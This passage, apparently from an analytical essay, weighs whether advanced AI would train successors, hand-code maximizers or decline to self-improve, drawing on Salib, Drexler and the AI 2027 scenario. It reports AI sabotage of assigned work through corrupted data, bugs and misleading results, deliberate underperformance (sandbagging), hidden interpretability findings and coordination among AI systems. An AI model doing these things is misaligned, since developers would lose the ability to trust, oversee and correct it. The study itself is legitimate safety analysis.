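A competent programmer could write this loop today, but it probably wouldn't work very well. The loop can't choose a good plan if the model doesn't generate one, and it favours plans whose chances of success the model overestimates. The contributor who suggested it called it inefficient, weird and a very bad idea for most goals, but expected that enough effort would make it more efficient.

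The loop also relies on a trained network for its plans and predictions. An AI could therefore switch to written goals and still use gradient-based training, and it might keep training the network inside the loop for as long as that improved the plans.

### Reasons to go on training

To hand-code its entire successor, an AI would have to write general competence as code, which nobody knows how to do, and state its goals precisely. It could also fall behind competitors that kept training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two AI systems start out equal. One keeps training and doubles its research output every four months, while the other stops for a year to write a successor from scratch. By the end of the year, the first produces eight times as much research as the second, so the new successor has to be eight times as productive as its maker to catch up.

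An AI with no close rival could spend a year hand-coding a successor without being overtaken, and one that was good enough at programming might need only a week. So competition is a strong reason for AI systems slightly better than today's to keep training networks, but it becomes a weaker reason the further ahead the builder is.

The builder may also have less reason to distrust training than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that the first AI systems to match human researchers can start by aligning a slightly more capable successor that they can still trust, rather than something vastly more intelligent than themselves. They might use the method that worked for their own makers, training a network on difficult instruction-following tasks and relying on it to generalize.

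Building successors in small steps preserves an AI's values only if each step keeps nearly all of them. After ten successors, about 74% of the original values remain if each successor keeps 97% of its maker's values, but only about 22% remain if each keeps 86%. An AI could limit this drift by storing its original weights and having the stored copy judge every later successor. But the stored copy might be a poor judge of a system ten steps more capable than itself.

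Training might still be replaced eventually. In one forum exchange, a contributor thought careful use of today's methods could lead to wildly superhuman AI, but expected AI researchers to discover new paradigms before then. They also agreed that a planet-sized computer would very likely run something totally different from machine learning. They were predicting a switch away from training, but not necessarily to an explicit maximizer.

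### Building nothing

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argued that an AI that distrusts training might decline to build a successor rather than find another way to build one. People worry that a more capable AI with different goals would push them aside, and an AI has the same reason to worry about a more capable one that it builds.

He imagines an AI, AI1, that was rewarded during training for making paperclips. AI1 considers training a better system, AI2, with a copy of its own reward function. If that function rewards each system only for the paperclips it makes itself, AI2 would compete with AI1 for steel.

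Training AI1 and AI2 with the same reward function wouldn't ensure that they had the same goal. Suppose AI1 made its clips by bending metal during training, and came to value bending. AI2 then discovers that casting clips from molten metal is faster, and comes to value casting. The reward function would rate AI2 as an improvement, but AI2 would cast the metal that AI1 wants bent. AI1 can't just copy its goal into AI2, because that goal is spread across billions of weights that AI1 can't interpret.

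Salib also considers ways AI1 could improve without training. It could make millions of exact copies of itself, but if its goal is to maximize the metal that *it* bends, each copy would compete with it. He expects such goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system only for what it does itself. AI1 could also run on faster hardware, but this might require building a chip factory, which people could notice. Running much faster might also change its priorities.

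In his account, whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which AI systems become able to improve themselves, to recognize the risk of doing so, and to align an improved version with their current goals. The table lists the possible orders, with his initial rating of the danger to people.

| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognize, align | Improves at first, then stops until it can align successors | Moderate |
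| Improve, align, recognize | Improves without a pause | High |
| Recognize, improve, align | Waits until it can align successors | Low |
| Recognize, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, recognize, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognize | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks "recognize, improve, align" is by far the most likely order in which AI will gain these abilities, because he expects the easier ones to come first. Nearly everyone can understand the risk of a more capable AI with different goals, few people can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that AI progress will level off for a time at roughly human level, at least if the AI systems have any influence over it. He would also be fairly optimistic if alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, since people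 would probably solve alignment soon too.

The first part of this order fits what has happened so far. Salib found that GPT-4 could explain the risk that one AI poses to another, though it wasn't very good at machine-learning research. Useful research agents came later.

But an AI can explain a risk without acting on it. A forum contributor pointed out that a language-model agent asked to speed up code for graphics chips will reorder operations and write tests, but is very unlikely to investigate whether the code will train a competitor. Anthropic's models have become much better at speeding up AI training code, and progress hasn't levelled off. Developers still choose the tasks, so this isn't a fair test of Salib's prediction, but it shows that understanding the argument isn't enough to make today's models stop.

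His argument also applies best to trained networks. He acknowledges that goals are unreadable in current machine learning but not in every possible AI. A maximizer whose written goal was the total number of paperclips in the world could give its successor the same goal, so building one would be much less risky for it. An AI that starts as a network has more reason to stop improving itself than one that starts as a maximizer, so the classic argument might apply only if the first AI is a maximizer.

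### AI progress without a self-improver

In Salib's story and in Agent-4's, one AI decides what to do about its own replacement. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questioned whether advanced AI needs to include such a system. He pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, such as translation, engineering design, and the development of new services. AI could then speed up AI research without any system improving itself. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and progress wouldn't depend on them.

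Drexler concluded that strongly self-modifying agents become less useful even as they get easier to build, because by then people would probably already have general superintelligent capabilities without them.

For example, suppose a company wants a better translation system. One tool gathers text, another trains a new network, a third compares it with the old one, and a person approves the release. None of these tools has goals that depend on what the new translator values, so none has a reason of its own to avoid training. The company would compare cost and quality to choose between a trained network and written code for each part. Google already does something similar, using an AI-written scheduling rule in its data centers and trained networks for language.

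Drexler also argues that a system made up of rational agents need not maximize any utility function, so a collection of services might not be coherent even if each service were perfectly coherent.

Companies now use AI as Drexler expected in one important respect, which is that people set the research priorities and AI systems do the tasks. But he expected a variety of specialized tools, whereas a single general model now writes the code, runs the experiments and analyses the results over many hours. He also thought competitive pressure would give people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. That is plausible while human judgement is still good enough and fast enough to be worth waiting for. But in the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain's staff can barely follow the research any more, and the company comes to depend on Agent-4.

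He also warned that advanced AI services could make it easier to develop dangerous agents. So somebody might build one even if most people had no need for it.

### The least cautious builder

If one AI refuses to build a successor, another can still build it. If 99 out of 100 AI systems refuse because they expect a successor to have different goals, and the remaining one builds it anyway, the next generation comes from the AI that was least concerned about that risk.

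The number of systems matters less than how independently they decide. If each of 100 systems independently has a 1% chance of going ahead, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. If all 100 are copies of the same model and decide alike, the chance is closer to 1%. Salib expects that only a few AI systems will be able to improve themselves at first. He also thinks they could cooperate more easily than rival companies can, because they could show each other their code or, if they are identical copies, infer each other's plans.

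The AI systems would also have to deal with human developers, who might simply order them to do the work. Salib suggests that the systems could sabotage it by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing misleading results, but this would be risky. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 does most of its assigned tasks partly because the company would notice if it stopped being useful and would train that behaviour away. It secretly underperforms on research that might expose it, and it gets caught. Copies of Agent-4 with random noise added do *better* on some of this research, which suggests that Agent-4 had been putting effort into doing it badly. Developers would probably put similar pressure on a real model that avoided working on its successors.

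Some people in the forum discussions doubt that a careless builder would exist, arguing that nearly any agent with goals wants its successors to share them. Others answer that a language model can seem to have different values in different contexts, so it may not have a lasting goal that would make it care whether its successors share its goals.

The argument about the least cautious builder is usually a reply to people who think AI will hold back, but it also weakens the case for switching to written goals. An AI has a reason to switch only if it cares a lot about what its successor will pursue. Competition favours the AI that cares least, and that AI will most likely use the quickest method, which for now is training.

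### Reading the network first

An AI's distrust of training and its difficulty in writing down its goals both arise because it can't read what is in a network's weights. Interpretability research tries to fix this, and could lead to successors that are neither freshly trained nor written from scratch.

A builder could edit a network's weights directly by finding the part that produces a habit or a goal and changing it. A 27-billion-parameter model has raised its own maths score by editing its weights, but nobody has shown a model reliably changing its own goals this way.

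Another possibility is to extract a program from the network. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe how Agent-4 might do it:

1. Run huge numbers of experiments on tiny networks to learn how they work.
2. Use the results to find readable and more efficient programs for tasks such as recognizing images.
3. Work out which of these techniques still work on larger networks.
4. Use them to identify the important parts of Agent-4 itself.

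In the story's racing ending, Agent-4 rewrites much of its own network as readable code, though the code is very long and obscure. The result, Agent-5, is somewhere between a neural network and an ordinary program.

Agent-4 gains capability as well as control from this. Gradient-based training can get stuck with a design that only a large change would improve. Networks also tend to learn many special-purpose tricks where one general method would do better. A language model can use a calculator as a tool, but calling it takes time. A builder that understood the network could, for example, put an exact calculator inside it.

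But a readable program isn't necessarily a maximizer. A program extracted from the network that copied the circular preferences among summaries might contain the two-out-of-three rule in plain code, and its preferences would still be circular. The builder could then see the cycle and fix it, but extracting the program wouldn't remove it.

An AI that could read goals in a network's weights could write those goals into a program, but it would also lose much of its reason to stop training. It could train a successor, read the successor's goals, and repair or discard it if they were wrong. In the slower ending of *AI 2027*, investigators find that Agent-4 has mostly solved interpretability and was hiding its discoveries so that it could align its successor to itself.

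Training networks until one passes an inspection of its goals works only if the AI reads those goals correctly. If the AI misses one bad goal in a hundred, it may end up with a network whose bad goal it can't see.

### A worked choice

An example with invented numbers helps show what the disagreement is about. Suppose an AI is choosing whether to train a successor, write an explicit maximizer or build nothing. Let f, the fidelity of training, be the share of the AI's goals that a trained successor would keep, from 0 to 1.

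- Training succeeds 90% of the time, and a success is worth 10 × f to the AI.
- Writing succeeds only 5% of the time, but a success is worth 9.8, because the written goal is nearly exact.
- Building nothing is worth 2, which is the value to the AI of carrying on as it is.

The answer depends on what happens after a failure. If a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing, perhaps because a faulty successor takes its computers, then training is worth 0.9 × 10f = 9f and writing is worth 0.05 × 9.8 = 0.49. If a failed attempt leaves the AI as it was, the AI can carry on, which is worth 2, so the value of each option rises by 2 times its chance of failure. Training is worth 9f + 0.1 × 2 = 9f + 0.2, and writing is worth 0.49 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.39.

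| Option | If failure leaves nothing | If failure leaves the AI as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Train, f = 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Train, f = 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Train, f = 0.9 | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| Write | 0.49 | 2.39 |
| Build nothing | 2 | 2 |

In the first case, training is best when f is above about 0.22, and otherwise the AI should build nothing. In the second, training is best when f is above about 0.24, and otherwise it should write a maximizer.

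Distrust of training isn't enough to make an AI switch to hand-coding. People who expect a switch and people who expect AI to hold back can agree that f is low. They disagree about whether the AI has a workable alternative and whether it could tolerate failure. When failure is disastrous, hand-coding needs more than a 20% chance of success to be better than building nothing, and more than 46% to be better than training with f = 0.5.

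When failure does no harm, even a small chance of success makes it worth trying to write a successor by hand, as long as the resources each attempt uses are worth less than 0.39. The AI could also keep trying, and if the attempts were independent, 14 of them would give a better than even chance of at least one success.

A failed attempt at a maximizer does little damage if the program can't plan, but it could be disastrous if the program plans well and its utility function leaves something out. The program's maker might not notice the omission until it acts.

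Suppose better interpretability raises f to 0.8 and the chance that writing succeeds to 50%. If failure leaves nothing, training is worth 7.2 and writing 4.9. If failure is harmless, they are worth 7.4 and 5.9. To match training, writing would need a success rate of about 73% in the first case and 69% in the second. An AI extremely good at programming might reach those rates, so the calculation doesn't rule out a later switch.

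The whole calculation assumes that the AI can put its options on a single scale, which an AI with incoherent preferences might not be able to do. Suppose it ranks the options from 1 (best) to 3 and applies the same two-out-of-three rule as the system that compared summaries:

| | Capability | Clear goals | Low cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Write | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Build nothing | 3 | 2 | 1 |

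This AI prefers training a network to writing a maximizer, writing a maximizer to building nothing, and building nothing to training a network. It would train a network if a developer asked it to choose between the first two, but write a maximizer if the only alternative were building nothing.
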